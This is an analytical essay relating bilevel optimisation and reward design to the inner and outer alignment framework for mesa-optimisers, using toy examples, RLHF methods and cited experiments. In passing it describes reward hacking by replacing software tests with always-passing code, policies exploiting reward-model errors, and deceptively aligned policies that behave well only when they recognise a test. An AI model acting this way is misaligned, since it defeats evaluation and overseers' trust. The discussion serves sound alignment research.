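A reformulation can also remove a level. *SAIL* (2024) starts with a bilevel formulation of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward to people's judgements of a language model's answers and train the model on that reward. In this setting each reward corresponds to exactly one optimal policy, and substituting the known formula for that policy leaves a single-level problem. *SAIL* notes that this substitution does not work for bilevel problems in general. Removing the level does not affect whether the people's judgements capture what they want. Outer alignment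 therefore cannot simply be a level, because it is still in question after the level is removed.

### A chain of three choices

A fair test of the common mapping needs a problem that contains both what people want and what the model pursues. The nested formula in Hubinger and colleagues' paper leaves out people's intentions, and a standard bilevel problem has room for only two objectives. The following chain is a construction for this comparison, assembled from definitions in the two literatures:

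1. The designer chooses a reward r so that the resulting actions score well on U, which measures what the designer wants.
2. Training chooses weights θ so that the model's actions score well on r, on average over the training inputs.
3. If the model searches, it chooses an action a for each input x so that a scores well on an internal criterion, g_θ(x, a).

The designer's choice and training together make up the reward-design problem of bilevel reinforcement learning. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) describes a version in which the upper level picks reward parameters to improve a designer's objective, and the lower-level agent optimises the resulting reward within fixed safety or resource limits. Training and the model's search together make up the nested formula of Hubinger and colleagues, written here for single actions instead of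 whole policies.

Optimisation researchers call a chain of this length a trilevel problem and have studied such problems since the 1980s. *A stochastic gradient method for trilevel optimization* (Giovannelli, Kent and Vicente, 2025) calls the parts the upper, middle and lower levels and shows how to reduce their number. If the lower level always has exactly one solution, the action is a function of the weights, and substituting that function leaves two levels. If training then has exactly one solution for each reward, the weights are a function of the reward, and the designer has an ordinary optimisation problem in r alone. The objectives U, r and g are still three different functions after both substitutions.

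Training is in the middle of the chain. It is the lower level with respect to the designer and the upper level with respect to the model's search, so writers call it both "inner" and "outer". *From Data to Rewards* (2025) describes bilevel reinforcement learning in which the outer objective concerns the reward parameters and an "inner loop" learns the policy. The inner problem is therefore training, as it is in Franceschi and colleagues' work. Jan Leike's *What is inner alignment?* uses RL², in which a network trained on many tasks learns to adapt within each of them. Here training is the "outer" problem and the tasks are the "inner" ones. A report that "the inner problem was not solved" could thus mean that training stopped too early or that a trained model planned badly.

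Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar double position in their discussion of Comprehensive AI Services, a model of the future in which AI services develop further services in a long chain. A service in the middle can be a meta-optimizer relative to the service below it and a mesa-optimizer relative to the one above, so "meta" and "mesa", like "upper" and "lower", depend on which neighbour it is compared with. By contrast, "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" both refer to a fixed point, the training objective. Inner alignment compares it with the model's own objective, and outer alignment compares it with people's intentions.

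Autor and colleagues also use the terms in their work on X-ray classifiers. They model a classifier as if it first learned the probability of pneumonia given the image, then converted that probability into a prediction that reflects the costs of the two kinds of error. By analogy with Hubinger and colleagues, they call the learning the outer alignment problem and the conversion the inner one. But both steps are tasks for the machine, whereas outer alignment in the 2019 paper is about how the machine's training objective compares with the intentions of people outside it. Autor and colleagues say that their two steps are a modelling device and that they do not claim the classifier is a mesa-optimizer.

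### Levels and relations

*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) describes bilevel problems as two nested sub-problems, called outer and inner. Each sub-problem has a variable and an objective, and its solution is a value of the variable, such as a reward, a set of weights or an action.

Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, pose each alignment problem as a gap between two objectives that has to be closed, and *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) does the same. In the chain, outer alignment is a relation between U and r, and inner alignment is one between r and g. The chain has three levels but only two relations between neighbours, so the levels and relations cannot be paired one to one.

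A relation of this kind can exist even when nothing is nested. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) identifies the alignment problem with the mismatch between people's actual goal and the proxy that training optimises, and one of its examples is ordinary classification, where the training problem has only one level. People may care about the number of wrong answers but train on the hinge loss, which is easier to optimise. For each example this loss is 1 minus the margin, or zero if the margin is above 1, where the margin is positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. If one classifier gets two examples right with margins of 0.1, its total hinge loss is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. If another gets one right with a margin of 1 and one wrong with a margin of −0.2, its total is 0 + 1.2 = 1.2. The second classifier has the lower hinge loss even though it makes more mistakes.

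*ARCANE* poses a bilevel problem with a manager and workers. It also defines a utility gap between the benefit to the people concerned and the proxy reward available to the workers, and calls reducing this gap the fundamental goal of alignment research. Solving the bilevel problem and reducing the gap can require different rewards, as the example in the next part shows.

Measuring a gap between r and g requires comparing them, which *An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization* argues is impossible in general. The base objective scores whole systems, since training uses it to choose between them. The mesa-objective scores the candidates that one particular system searches over. Because the two functions take different kinds of input, the post argues, it is unclear what it would mean for them to agree, on the training data or anywhere else. The post describes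 the word "gap" as misleading and expresses doubt that robust alignment is possible at all.

A commenter under the post suggests comparing the two objectives by using each to score the same outputs. Training usually scores a system through its outputs, so one can write the base objective as an average of scores for individual outputs. The candidates in the system's internal search also lead to outputs, so each output can take the score of the best internal candidate that would produce it. In the chain, the average reward is a function of the weights and can't be compared directly with g, but r is a function of actions, and so is g for any given input. Another commenter makes the same point with two robots, one of which wants to fill the world with paperclips and the other with staples. Each searches only over its own actions, but their goals conflict because both concern the same world.

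The reply assumes that training selects on outputs alone, which is not quite true if it also penalises large weights, and that there is an identifiable search with an identifiable criterion. The comparison should also concern how the two objectives rank actions, not the numbers they assign, because a criterion five times as large as the reward would lead to exactly the same actions. So the objection shows that "agreement" needs a definition, but not that r and g can never agree. The comparison is easy in a case as simple as the next one.

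### A failure with every level at its optimum

Suppose a designer wants the output 3 for every input:

U(a) = −(a − 3)²

The reward has the same shape, with a centre c that the designer chooses:

r(a) = −(a − c)²

The model searches for the action that maximises

g_θ(x, a) = −(a − θx)²

Every training input is x = 1. Like the chain, this example is constructed from the definitions and does not model any real system.

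The solution starts at the lowest level. For given θ and x, the best action by the model's criterion is a = θx, which equals θ in training. The reward is then −(θ − c)², so training finds θ = c. The designer's score in training is therefore −(c − 3)², which is highest at c = 3. With c = 3, the reward is identical to what the designer wants, training finds θ = 3, and the model outputs 3 and scores 0, the highest possible score.

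Nothing is wrong by the standards of optimisation, since each choice is the unique optimum. Training and the model's search even satisfy the strong-convexity conditions that Giovannelli and colleagues impose on the middle and lower levels, after a change of sign turns maximisation into minimisation.

Then an input of x = 2 arrives. The model's criterion is now −(a − 6)², so the model outputs 6, again the exact optimum for that criterion. This output scores −9 on both the reward and U. The scores are low because r and g are the same function of a when x = 1 but different functions when x = 2, not because any level was solved badly. Hanada makes the general point that a mesa-optimizer's objective and the training cost only have to agree on the training data, and adds that this can happen with any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that learns to predict the next word.

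A wrong reward causes a different kind of failure. If the designer mistakenly centres the reward on 4, training finds θ = 4 and the model outputs 4 at x = 1, which earns the maximum reward but scores −1 on U. Anyone who knows that the answer should be 3 can see this error in the training outputs. Checking outputs at x = 1 would not reveal the failure that occurs with the correct reward.

| Centre of the reward | Input x | Output | Score on r | Score on U |
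|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 (training) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | −9 | −9 |
| 4 | 1 (training) | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | −16 | −25 |
| 1.5 | 1 (training) | 1.5 | 0 | −2.25 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3 | −2.25 | 0 |

The rows with a centre of 1.5 show why solving the upper level is not the same as achieving outer alignment. Suppose the designer knows that the model multiplies its input by θ, and that it will be trained only at x = 1 and used only at x = 2. The best reward is then centred on 1.5. Training finds θ = 1.5, so the model gives the wrong answer throughout training but outputs exactly 3 in use. This reward does not match what the designer wants, because a system that maximised it everywhere would always output 1.5. It fails outer alignment, but it is the correct solution to the designer's problem. The manager in the earlier example similarly set a target of 6 to obtain a delivery of 3. For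 *ARCANE*, this means that a manager who wants the best result may sometimes have to widen the gap between the proxy and the true utility.

Compensating in this way takes knowledge that alignment researchers usually lack. In *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, Salas (2025) gives three readings of a bilevel problem. Two of them treat it as a game between a leader and a follower. In the third, there is only the leader's problem, and the lower level is the leader's model of how the follower will react. The third reading fits the designer best, and it shows the weakness of compensating, because a choice based on a wrong model can be wrong too. If the network ignored x and always output θ, the reward centred on 1.5 would produce 1.5 in use, while the accurate reward centred on 3 would have produced 3. A designer who doesn't know what the network will pursue has good reason to make the reward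 describe the goal accurately, even though the upper-level mathematics doesn't require it.

Making the model more flexible would not guarantee the right answer at both inputs. No value of θ in the current model gives 3 at both. If the model had an adjustable constant b and output θx + b, then θ = 0 and b = 3 would give the right answer everywhere. But training at x = 1 requires only that θ + b = 3, which the original solution, θ = 3 and b = 0, also satisfies. More varied data would help more directly. If half the training inputs were x = 2, the original one-parameter model would settle at θ = 1.8 and output 1.8 at x = 1 and 3.6 at x = 2. Both answers are wrong, but the average score over the two inputs improves from −4.5 to −0.9, and the remaining errors show up in training.

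Because this failure depends on the data, its classification again depends on the disputed definitions. The failure is outer under the definition in Wentworth's *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, because the model with θ = 3 does perfectly in training and badly at x = 2. It is inner under Hubinger's definition, because the reward centred on 3 is right for every input and the model scores −9 at x = 2. Neither classification implies that a level was left unsolved.

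### What the lower level needs in order to exist

This invented example specifies g, so implicit differentiation gives the rate at which the action changes with the weights. The slope of g in a is −2(a − θx), its curvature is −2 and its mixed derivative is 2x, so da/dθ = 2x/2 = x. Backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients through a network, would give the same rate by following the model's calculations, if the search consists of differentiable steps. Training a real network can therefore work without anyone knowing g or recognising those steps as a search.

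Each training update therefore accounts for how the model's action will change with θ, as an upper level should, but only at training inputs and without identifying the objective behind the action. Hubinger and colleagues state that, in their formula, the base optimizer selects a mesa-optimizer by its policy, not by the mesa-objective that produced that policy. By contrast, the Stackelberg leader Salas describes knows the follower's decision problem and can work out the response to any choice, including choices never tried.

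The formula also assumes that the model finds the best policy for its own objective. Real searches are limited, and a limited search can hide a bad objective. Suppose the model's search starts at a = 0 and takes only one step, covering half the distance to θx. At the training input x = 1, the model outputs θ/2, so training on the correct reward settles on θ = 6, and the model outputs 3 and scores 0. With time for a second step, the same model outputs 4.5 at that input and scores −2.25. With unlimited time, it outputs 6 and scores −9.

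This is suboptimality alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues also illustrate with a model that can achieve its objective in two ways, a simple one that happens to suit the programmers and a complicated one that does not. The model behaves well until it has run long enough to find the complicated one. The same problem arises at the upper level when someone tunes a bilevel problem against a shortened lower-level run, as in the earlier case where one step of descent made a target of 12 look right. In that case, though, f is known, so one can check how far the run is from the minimum of f or continue the run. When g is unknown, good behaviour doesn't show whether the search has finished.

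Finally, the lower level may not exist. Like the maze agent with stored responses, a network could produce every output in the example without a search, by multiplying x by θ. It would fail at x = 2 in the same way, but training would be the last level in the chain, so there would be no g to differ from r.

We can still write a lower level for a network that multiplies x by θ, because its output a = θx maximises −(a − θx)². Autor and colleagues openly use such an as-if description to help derive what their classifier's outputs reward. But any function can be described this way, just as momentum has a small objective that restates its update rule, so the description cannot show that the network contains a search. Showing that would require evidence about how the network computes its outputs.

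Bilevel theory has a condition that sounds similar. Salas counts a leader's decision as feasible only if the follower's problem has at least one solution, and warns that many books and papers leave this condition unstated. But a follower's problem without a solution still has an objective and a set of options, and the leader can avoid decisions that lead to it, whereas a network that does not search has no such problem at all.

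The table sets out how far the features of a bilevel problem carry over to training and the model's search.

| Feature of a bilevel problem | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Nesting of one optimisation inside another | Yes, if the model searches |
| Dependence of the lower choice on the upper one | Yes: the action depends on the weights, and the weights on the reward |
| Anticipation of the lower level's response | In part: training takes account of the model's actions, but only at training inputs |
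| A specified lower-level objective | No: people specify r, but training produces g |
| Guaranteed optimality of the lower-level solution | No: the model's search may be limited or mistaken |
| Existence of a lower-level problem | Not guaranteed: a model may produce its outputs without searching |

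## Lower-level objectives that someone writes down

In reward design, the lower-level problem is training, and its objective is a reward function that a person writes or a program produces. The upper-level objective is a second criterion for evaluating the trained policy, also written down by a person. The bilevel description is literal here because it requires no assumption about whether the trained network itself runs a search.

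### The optimal reward problem

Designers usually reward a reinforcement learning agent for exactly what they want it to achieve. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked instead which reward leads an agent to achieve the most. They kept two functions apart: the reward r, from which the agent learns, and a fitness function F, which scores the agent's whole history. The optimal reward is

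r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the history that results when a given agent learns from r in a randomly drawn environment. The upper level chooses r, and the lower level is the agent's learning. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call these two nested searches. They require the set of candidate rewards to include one that simply copies F, so the optimal reward can't do worse than the copy. Whether it does better is a matter for experiment.

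In one of the 2009 experiments, an agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every time step on which it is not hungry, and eating relieves hunger for one step. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

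| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Fitness depends only on hunger, so a reward that copied it would have the same value in both columns. The best reward instead gives a hungry agent 0.04 less per step when it is thirsty. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst, but agents rewarded too much for relieving their thirst didn't eat often enough.

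The thirst penalty gave the agents immediate feedback about drinking, which would benefit them only later. An agent rewarded only for eating could eventually learn that drinking helps it to eat, since its learning algorithm converges to the best policy given unlimited experience, but these agents lived for only 75,000 steps.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) generalised this explanation, arguing that designers should often give an agent a different goal from their own because the agent is limited. They tested a simulated bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. When it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. In one version, the bird can see a worm only when it is on the same square and cannot remember which squares it has already checked.

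| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 |
| Learns from the designer's reward, 1 per worm | 0.0000086 |
| Learns from the best internal reward found | 0.0745 |
| Keeps track of where worms could be | 0.1153 |

With the designer's reward, the bird did far worse than one moving at random. The best internal reward gave a weight of only 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions that the bird had not recently taken from its current square. This made the bird search the corridors systematically, and it ate about 65% as many worms as the agent with a proper memory.

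In another version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A separate search found the best internal reward for each planning depth. The advantage over the designer's reward disappeared at a depth of eight steps, which is enough to reach a worm from anywhere. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent never needs a reward different from the designer's. Sorg's dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), is subtitled "Designing Effective Reward for Bounded Agents".

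An optimal reward, like the earlier reward centred on 1.5, can solve the designer's problem without being outer aligned. A reward that suits a limited agent may have to change when the agent becomes more capable.

A calculation shows a similar effect in language models. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the choice of a model's reward as a Stackelberg game. In the standard method, the model is rewarded for its responses but penalised for moving away from a base model. The best policy multiplies the base model's probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose β = 1 and the base model gives a good answer, worth 1, with probability 0.1 and a bad answer, worth 0, with probability 0.9. If the rewards equal these values, the good answer's probability rises only to about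 0.23. A reward of 5 for the good answer raises it to about 0.94. A designer who cares only about the answers should therefore exaggerate the reward if it is correct. If the reward is an imperfect estimate, exaggerating it also amplifies its errors.

### Adjusting a designer's hints

An agent that receives a reward only at its goal learns little until it happens to get there. Practitioners therefore add auxiliary rewards for apparent progress, which can lead the agent to pursue the hints and neglect the goal. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, let an upper-level problem decide how much to use the hints. They train the agent on the blended reward

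r_φ(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) r_p(s, a) + φ₃(s) r_aux(s, a)

for action a in state s. Here r_p is the primary reward, r_aux is the designer's hint, and the three φ functions are adjustable. The bilevel problem is

choose φ and γ to maximise J(θ) − λγ, where θ = Alg(r_φ, γ)

J(θ) is the policy's expected return on the primary reward alone, and Alg is the learning algorithm that produces the policy. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the algorithm gives to later rewards. Penalising a large γ favours blended rewards that give useful feedback soon after each action.

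The lower level here is the point where an algorithm ends up, which need not minimise any function. Gupta and colleagues point out that the update commonly called the policy gradient is not the gradient of any function. The upper level can adjust the reward to compensate for both bad hints and flaws like this one in the algorithm.

Their method repeats four steps:

1. Run the algorithm until the policy settles, so that its expected update Δ is zero.
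2. Differentiate the condition Δ = 0 to find how the settled policy would change with φ: dθ/dφ = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ ∂Δ/∂φ.
3. Multiply this by the slope of J with respect to θ, which gives the hypergradient.
4. Use the hypergradient to adjust φ, adjust γ in the same way, and resume training from the current policy.

The second step uses the same implicit differentiation, with the algorithm's update in place of the gradient of the lower-level objective. Approximating the inverse keeps the amount of computation proportional to the number of parameters.

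Gupta and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives. One adds the hints to the primary reward. The other, potential-based shaping, adds γ times the next hint, minus the current hint. They used two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (top score 500) and driving an underpowered car up a hill (top score about 1).

| Method | Pole, good hints | Pole, bad hints | Car, good hints | Car, partly useful hints |
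|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilevel method | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Simple sum | 498.9 | 9.04 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based shaping | 8.98 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The bilevel method was the only one that did well in all four tests, though it was not the best in either pole test. Shaping had odd results because following good advice lowered the agent's reward. If every recommended action has a hint of 1 and γ is 0.99, an agent that keeps following the advice gets 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 each time. Shaping is guaranteed not to change which policies are best only when the hints depend on states, and these hints depended on actions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about shaping as its inventors intended it.

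In a grid task, a bad hint gave 50 points for entering the centre square, while the goal was worth 100. Such a bonus can lead an agent to keep returning to the centre. The upper level learned to penalise entering the centre instead of rewarding it. In a harder task with a simulated running robot, all the methods learned at first, but when the experimenters quadrupled the penalty for effort, only the bilevel methods made progress.

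These results depend on the primary reward, r_p, being right. J measures success by r_p, so if r_p were wrong, the method would adjust the hints to serve the wrong goal.

### Learning from human feedback

For many tasks nobody can write a satisfactory primary reward. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, used people's judgements instead and stated reinforcement learning from human feedback as a bilevel problem. A person compares two trajectories, τ₀ and τ₁, which are records of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. A reward model with parameters ν predicts the choice from the total reward R that it gives each trajectory:

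P_ν(τ₀ preferred) = e^R(τ₀) / (e^R(τ₀) + e^R(τ₁))

Totals of 2 and 1, for example, imply that people will choose the first trajectory about 73% of the time. With y = 1 when the person prefers τ₀ and y = 0 otherwise, the bilevel problem is

choose ν to maximise E[y log P_ν(τ₀ preferred) + (1 − y) log P_ν(τ₁ preferred)], with τ₀ and τ₁ drawn from the policy θ*(ν)

θ*(ν) = the θ that maximises the expected return on the reward r_ν

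Earlier methods trained a policy on the current reward, collected comparisons of its trajectories, fitted a new reward to those comparisons and repeated the process. When fitting the reward, they treated the comparisons as fixed data. But changing the reward also changes the policy, and therefore the trajectories that people compare. In most bilevel problems in machine learning, by contrast, the upper-level data come from a fixed source such as a validation set.

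A case with two possible trajectories shows what the earlier methods left out. Suppose the policy produces trajectory A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and the upper level gives them scores U_A and U_B. The expected score is pU_A + (1 − p)U_B. Writing a prime for the derivative with respect to ν, its slope is

pU_A′ + (1 − p)U_B′ + p′(U_A − U_B)

The first two terms are the changes in the scores themselves. The last is the effect of the policy shifting from one trajectory to the other, and it is zero if the data are fixed. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate this effect with the hypergradient. Their algorithm takes a set number of policy steps before each change to the reward, so it approximates θ*(ν).

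They tested it on simulated robots that had to walk, open a door or press a button. Simulated teachers, who chose according to a known true reward and sometimes made mistakes, stood in for people. The method needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods. After 500,000 steps, its robot could open the door, while one trained with the earlier method PEBBLE got stuck. Because the true reward was known, the experimenters could check directly whether the policies scored well on it, which isn't possible with real people.

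The formula measures how well the reward predicts people's choices, not how much they like what the policy does. If people choose one trajectory of a pair 99% of the time and the reward predicts exactly that, the expected score is about −0.06. If the two trajectories are equally good and people are evenly split, the best possible expected score is log ½, about −0.69. Taking account of the policy's response can therefore favour a policy that mixes good and bad trajectories over one that is consistently good. Scoring each trajectory directly, which the general form of PARL allows, would avoid this problem, but someone would have to supply the scores.

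### What followed PARL

Much of the later work concerns the conditions under which such methods provably converge. PARL's proof assumes that each reward has a unique best policy and that the lower-level problem satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. Stated for a loss f with minimum f*, this requires

(slope of f)² ≥ 2μ(f − f*)

for some fixed μ above zero. The slope can then be zero only where f is at its minimum, so gradient descent can't stall at a bad policy.

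Chakraborty and colleagues say that common types of policy satisfy the PL condition. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, say that the condition generally fails for these policies. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, give a counterexample in which a smooth policy gives every action a positive probability but can still get stuck at a suboptimal point. A proof for general policies therefore cannot simply assume that the PL condition holds.

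Researchers compare these methods by how many samples they need to reduce the squared size of the hypergradient to a small ε. According to Gaur and colleagues, two methods from 2025 that avoid second derivatives needed on the order of ε^−3.5 samples for finite problems and ε^−3 for continuous ones. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* lowered this to ε^−2 and dropped PARL's assumption of a unique best policy. If ε is 0.1, these rates give about 3,200, 1,000 and 100 samples, before constants and logarithmic factors.

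Zeng and colleagues add a bonus for random behaviour, which makes the best policy unique, and gradually reduce it to zero. This solves the original problem, whereas earlier methods kept the bonus and solved an altered one. The number of samples needed grows as ε^−10, which is 10 billion on the same scale, compared with ε^−3 when their method keeps the bonus fixed.

Gaur and colleagues also reach ε^−2, while updating the reward, the policy and the policy's value estimates together. They derive the conditions needed for convergence from the network's design and starting point, but their guarantee covers only the best policy within a limited region around a reference policy. The guarantee also doesn't require the model of people's preferences to be correct, so it can hold even when the method converges on a reward that misrepresents what people want.

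*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) reverses PARL's levels. It treats the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower, because developers repeatedly retrain the reward model on the policy's latest outputs. The upper level therefore trains the policy, and the lower level fits the reward model. Depending on the paper, the "inner problem" in learning from human feedback may be either training the policy or fitting the reward model.

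The reversal matters for training because a leader should anticipate how its outputs will change the follower. Standard training ignores this effect. Gauthier and colleagues show that a policy can then exploit errors in the reward model, which retraining on the resulting data reinforces. They call this alignment collapse. Their simplest correction adds to the reward a positive multiple of

−(predicted reward − true value)

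The correction is negative if the reward model gives 8 to a response worth 5, and positive if it gives 4. The true value is normally unknown, so a second version estimates the error from how the prediction changed when developers last retrained the reward model.

They tested both versions on a billion-parameter language model, using another model to supply preferences and a third to judge 817 pairs of answers. The version with access to the preference model beat standard training in 63.22% of the comparisons that were not ties. The version without access won 54.63%, with 374 ties. So most of the gain depended on information that developers do not usually have. Gauthier and colleagues note that the exact form of the correction also gives a bonus to outputs that push the reward model towards overrating them, so anticipation can itself cause harm.

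### Learning rules found by search

The lower-level objective can be explicit even if no person chose it. In *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018), Houthooft and colleagues searched for a loss function that would teach agents well. The loss was a small network that took in the agent's recent experience. They made many random changes to its parameters, trained an agent with each version, and moved the parameters towards the versions whose agents earned more reward. Agents trained on the resulting loss learned faster than agents trained with a standard method on several families of tasks, including some outside the range used in the search.

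The DiscoRL project extended the search from a loss to a whole learning rule. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in Nature in 2025, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues trained a network to produce targets, and an agent learns by moving its policy and predictions towards them. They improved this network with gradients computed through the learning of many agents in many environments. The resulting rule beat all existing ones on the Atari games, a standard benchmark, and several leading methods on benchmarks that the search had not used. Anyone can compute the agent's loss at each step, but the network that produces the targets is as hard to interpret as other networks.

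*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) searches over programs instead. Each program contains a loss function and the code for any other quantities it needs. A language model rewrites part of one program or combines two, and the search keeps programs that train agents well. The researchers banned several standard techniques, such as learning from estimates of future reward, to encourage new ideas. The best programs reached 0.65 to 0.69 with GPT-5.2 and 0.37 to 0.47 with Claude 4.5 Opus, on a scale where 1 is the reference maximum over five tasks.

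The search takes a lot of compute because it tests every program with 25 complete training runs. Ten generations at about 30 hours each take nearly two weeks on four processors. The score uses the best policy from any point in training, so a program whose agents learn well and then deteriorate can still score highly. Sygkounas and colleagues can read every candidate's lower-level objective, but this upper-level score may still favour a poor one.

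### The inner maximisation in adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the word "inner" for yet another search. Its purpose is to make a classifier resist small changes to its inputs, such as alterations to an image that a person would not notice. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), state the problem as

choose θ to minimise the average over training examples of max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

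Here x is an input, y is its correct label, L is the loss and δ is a change to x within a set limit. The "inner maximisation" is an attacker's search for the δ that increases the loss most. Suppose a classifier's score for the correct label is 2x₁ − x₂ and the attacker may change x₁ and x₂ by up to 0.1 each. The best attack lowers x₁ by 0.1 and raises x₂ by 0.1, which cuts the score by 0.3.

Adversarial training is a min–max problem, so the two objectives are opposed by design. This opposition isn't an inner alignment failure, because the attacker is part of the training procedure and the finished classifier need not run any search. If the attacker searches badly, the inner problem remains unsolved and the classifier may look safer than it is. Training with a stronger attack would address that, but it would not show whether some other network had learned the wrong goal.

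### What a written objective makes possible

A written objective can be compared directly with the designer's criterion. For example, the best reward for the hungry agent includes a 0.04 penalty for thirst, which the fitness measure does not count. One can also score the same behaviour by both functions. In the grid task, an agent that enters the centre twice collects 100 points in bonuses, as much as for reaching the goal, but earns no primary reward. If the training procedure is differentiable, the hypergradient shows how to change the reward to improve the upper-level score.

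These advantages do not always occur together. The programs that Sygkounas and colleagues evolved are readable, but the search makes discrete changes to code, so it cannot follow a gradient. DiscoRL's rule is differentiable but hard to read.

Writing down the lower-level objective doesn't reveal the trained policy's own aims. In PARL's formula, θ*(ν) is whichever policy earns the highest return on r_ν in the training environment, regardless of how it does so. Two policies that act identically there are equally good solutions, even if one would pursue a different goal in another environment.

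*Reward Function Design*, an online introduction to the subject, describes a concrete way for this to happen. Many agents judge their plans with a learned value function, which estimates the reward that a situation will lead to. Training brings the value function close to the written reward, but the two diverge in unfamiliar situations. The introduction associates this gap with inner misalignment and contrasts it with a flawed reward. For example, if a reward gives points for passing software tests, a program could earn them by replacing the tests with code that always reports success. Someone reading the reward might notice this flaw, but would not be able to see the gap between the reward and the value function.

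### Whether the upper level can catch a wrong goal

The upper level doesn't need to know what a policy pursues to catch failures that appear in the behaviour it evaluates. Chakraborty and colleagues describe their upper level as a test of whether the policy is aligned. Gupta and colleagues' upper level corrected the centre bonus without any information about the agent's internal goals.

But PARL's upper level scores trajectories that the policy produces in the environment where it was trained. It would give the door-seeking and red-seeking policies the same score in the mazes where every door is red, so the scores would provide no basis for changing the reward.

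The upper level could instead evaluate policies in new mazes with blue doors, where the red-seeking policy would fail. That would detect the problem, but changing the reward might not fix it. If doors are the only red things in the training mazes, no reward for reaching doors can favour a door-seeking policy over a red-seeking one. The designer would have to change the mazes, which means adding the training data to the upper-level variables.

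Changing the reward sometimes raises the score on the new cases without correcting what the policy has learned. For the earlier model that multiplies its input, an upper level that evaluated only x = 2 would choose the reward centred on 1.5. The model would then give the intended output of 3 at x = 2, but an incorrect output of 4.5 at x = 3.

A larger and more varied evaluation makes such accidents less likely, though rare failures remain hard to find. If a policy misbehaves in one situation in 10,000, 10,000 independent tests have about a 37% chance of missing it. A deceptively aligned policy is even harder to detect because it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, so more tests of the same kind would not expose it. Distinguishing it from a policy with the intended goal requires either a test it does not recognise or evidence about how it chooses its actions.

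## Objectives that emerge inside a trained model

Researchers who suspect that a trained network pursues an objective of its own can ask three questions:

1. Who wrote the objective? A person or a program may have written it, or training may have produced it.
2. Can anyone read it off the network's weights or internal activity?
3. Does altering it change behaviour as predicted? If researchers edit the network's goal, it should pursue the new goal as competently as it pursued the old one.

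Altering the objective is the most demanding test, because a network can contain information that has no effect on what it does.

### Why training might produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks favour networks that search. A few fixed rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Chess and Go have far too many positions to store an answer for each, but one general method of looking ahead works in every position.

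They illustrate the argument with a small model. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. It costs f(x) bits to build a search that can apply x bits to whatever situation it meets. Training divides its remaining bits among the N situations, so each one receives

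(P − f(x))/N + x

The model assumes that training selects the x that makes this total largest. With P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², figures chosen here only for illustration, the results are:

| Kinds of situation, N | Best x | Bits per situation | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Search adds almost nothing in the simplest environment, but in the most varied one it is worth the entire budget.

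Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model relies on questionable simplifications. Gradient descent doesn't choose x directly, and its small steps may never reach a search procedure if a partial one is useless. A penalty on computing time also favours stored rules. A bias towards short descriptions favours search instead, because a general method for solving mazes can take less space than directions through one very long maze. Training on a single maze could then produce a network that solves others.

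None of this determines which criterion the search will use.

### Networks trained to learn

Some researchers deliberately train networks to contain a learning procedure. In meta-reinforcement learning, a network is trained on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. At each step, the network receives an observation, its last action and the reward for that action. Its state carries over across all attempts at a task and resets when a new task begins. Training slowly adjusts the weights to raise the total reward per task.

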